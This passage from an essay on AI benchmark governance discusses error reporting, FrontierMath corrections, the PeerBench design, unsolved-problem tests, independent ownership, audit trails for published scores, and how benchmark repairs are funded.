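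Financial benchmarks already have complaint procedures of this sort under the IOSCO principles. In AI, Epoch had promised to update FrontierMath "periodically", without giving a deadline. Once its review had found the problem, Epoch acted quickly, posting a public warning on 11 May and releasing corrected problems 32 days later. Princeton's HAL team took about as long just to add notes beside its old numbers.

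Meeting deadlines for answering complaints takes staff time, and a rival could swamp a measure's owner with weak ones. Requiring evidence for each complaint, such as the task, the right answer and a derivation, would discourage this. Checking can still take a lot of work. At five hours a problem, one mathematician would need 1,750 hours, about a year's work, to check all 350 of the original FrontierMath problems once. Fixed deadlines might therefore suit an arithmetic test much better than a research-level one.

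Organisations that fund benchmarks could require a channel for reporting errors as a condition of their grants, and index makers could exclude tests without one. But people can only report errors they notice. Known errors in FrontierMath rose from 2% to 42% after a systematic search with AI's help, so requiring owners to audit the whole test every year would probably uncover more errors than relying on reports.

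Outsiders can also act when a benchmark's owner stays silent. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced Benchmark Reviews, in which Epoch audits other groups' benchmarks and labels them as verified, flawed or lacking enough information. Epoch labeled SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" after this kind of review. The label can warn readers who visit Epoch's site, but Epoch cannot change the official leaderboard.

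### Expiry dates and PeerBench

Setting an expiry date when a test is released would mean that no laboratory had to be the first to abandon it. Everyone would know in advance when the test would be retired, as banks eventually did with LIBOR. The test would also be less likely to stay in use out of habit, because somebody would have to argue for keeping it. A good test may expire too. ImageNet ranked image classifiers reliably for about a decade, and a three-year limit would have ended it early. The test's owner could allow renewal after a new audit.

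Some benchmarks continually replace their questions. LiveBench refreshes its tasks every month, and LiveCodeBench uses dated programming problems so that testers can choose ones newer than a model's training data. *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes PeerBench, a system that extends continual replacement to every task. Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype.

A contributor writes a private test and a program that marks the answers, then registers a hash of both, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the files later. All registered models take the test once, and at least three reviewers rate its quality from −1 to 2. The test joins a pool of fixed size, and the server retires an old test to make room, starting with any that have no weight. The server then publishes the retired test with the models' answers and never uses it again. If the pool holds 1,000 tests and 50 new ones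 arrive each week, a faulty test can affect new scores for at most 20 weeks.

Better tests count for more. If q is the reviewers' average rating and r is the contributor's reputation, the weight is

max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, r/100)).

A test with an average rating of −0.5 from a contributor with a reputation of 200 therefore still has a weight of 0.25, although its reviewers thought it worse than useless. Wohnig and colleagues say the formula is open to change, and this result would be a good reason to change it. The rule for reviewers may be a greater problem. Their reputation depends on how closely their ratings follow the final consensus, and they can see one another's ratings, so a reviewer who alone notices a wrong answer key would lose reputation for saying so.

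PeerBench also makes comparison harder, because models submitted at different times take different tests. The proposal includes scheduled sittings at which all registered models take the same secret test. This makes comparisons fair within a sitting, but comparing models from different sittings requires converting their scores, which has the weaknesses of linking.

### Secret tests and open problems

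Wohnig and colleagues try to keep tests secret from developers without hiding mistakes from outsiders. They would show reviewers small random samples before use and publish the tests afterwards. Each contributor would register a hash of the test, which proves that the contributor did not alter it between registration and publication. The hash cannot prove that the answers are right, or that the contributor didn't show the test to a friendly developer before registering it. If someone finds an error after publication, the server would have to recalculate past scores, because the faulty test has already counted towards the ranking.

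One proposal for researchers who need open tests is to keep retired questions available for practice and use secret ones only for certified scores, much as school examiners release past papers.

Another design avoids the need for secrecy by using problems that nobody had solved when the benchmark began, so there were no answers to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 of the unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model passes if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each problem expires once someone publishes a proof.

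A drawback of this design is that the test separates few models. Of the five that Adamczewski and Bloom tried, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four solved none. Errors are also possible, because someone has to translate each conjecture into Lean. If the translation left out a condition, a famous problem could become an easy one, and the computer would accept the proof. But any expert can inspect the few lines of translation, which makes this much better than a secret answer key.

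### Owners and official bodies

An independent owner gains nothing when a particular company ranks first, so it lacks the strongest reason to leave a flaw uncorrected. Few AI measures have an independent owner. OpenAI owns most of FrontierMath, Arena sells services to the companies it ranks, and OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, on which it is ranked. A less demanding rule would let a ranked company pay for a test but not own it or see the solutions. Epoch's 50-problem holdout comes close to meeting this rule, although OpenAI owns those problems too.

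Wohnig and colleagues suggest NIST, the US government's standards institute, or MLCommons, an industry consortium, as a neutral host. MLCommons has relevant experience from running MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computers run AI programs. It publishes results in numbered rounds, and companies can examine and challenge one another's results before publication. Rivals therefore have a formal way to report errors, and the organisers must settle them by a fixed date. But makers of the ranked computers are members of MLCommons, so the companies are largely regulating themselves. Marking a language model's answers also leaves more room for dispute than timing a computer.

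Although NIST is more independent of the companies, its guidance is generally voluntary, so it could recommend deadlines and version numbers but not enforce them. Government institutes have had more practical influence through software. Epoch runs its tests with Inspect, a free program from the UK's AI Security Institute, which makes the tests easier for others to repeat. Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 studies of flaws in benchmarks. Their review describes the problem to regulators but doesn't require benchmark owners to fix anything.

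Public buyers, such as ministries, could act without a new law by accepting a benchmark score in a bid only if the test had a current version number, a working channel for reporting errors and an audit in the past year. Conferences have similar power over academic benchmarks. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and Kochenderfer, 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that quality varied greatly and that some of the most widely used benchmarks had significant problems. Reviewers could ask for a completed checklist of such practices before accepting a paper that introduces a benchmark.

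### An audit trail for every score

The rules so far mostly depend on benchmark owners. The engineer Jatin Ganhotra proposes one that also applies to anyone who publishes a score: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would state who reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which details the tests require but the model isn't told, how the owner guarded against leaks, and how much uncertainty is left. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should give a second score for that part.

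Two models with the same headline score can differ on the second score, which counts only the unflagged tasks. Suppose that auditors have flagged 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks. Model A passes 380 of the unflagged tasks and 20 of the flagged ones, while model B passes 340 and 60. Both have a headline score of 80%, but A scores 95% on the unflagged tasks and B scores 85%. A buyer who saw both scores would know that B's headline result depends much more on tasks that may be broken or memorized.

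Ganhotra would hold companies' internal benchmarks to the same standard. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without disclosing what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. Outsiders cannot find errors in such a test, so a rule that covered only public benchmarks would give companies a reason to prefer their own.

Publishing a verdict on every task would do little to help developers game SWE-bench Verified or the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, because anyone can already find the tasks and solutions. The usual objection, that verdicts help developers game the test, applies more to FrontierMath, where a detailed explanation of each correction could give away the answer. Epoch could instead publish the type of error in each problem and whether each model's result changed, without the mathematics. Readers could then see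 which companies gained from the corrections, which would be especially useful given OpenAI's position.

Companies can already provide part of the revision record, as their footnotes about memorized test questions show, but no one requires them to provide the rest. Journals could require it for academic papers, and large customers could require it from suppliers, who currently have little reason to volunteer a second score that is lower than the first.

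### Paying for repairs

Someone has to do the work these rules require, and the rewards for it are poor. Wohnig and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers treat work on datasets as less prestigious than work on models. A researcher who fixes 40 answer keys in someone else's benchmark may have nothing to publish. Stanford HAI quotes the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo calling benchmarks a "public good", which fits Esposito and Zhang's account of why benchmark makers spend too little on accuracy.

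Building a meaningful test for the best models is also difficult. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but developers have a much clearer idea of how to do that than of how to build such a test.

Artificial Analysis depends partly on subscriptions, so it has little reason to maintain an old test whose results subscribers no longer read. The best-documented large correction of an AI benchmark in 2026 came from FrontierMath, which depends on support from OpenAI, a company it ranks. Wohnig and colleagues propose combining public funding with modest fees for each model submitted. Those fees would also come from ranked companies, but a benchmark owner that collects small fees from fifty companies can risk offending one of them.
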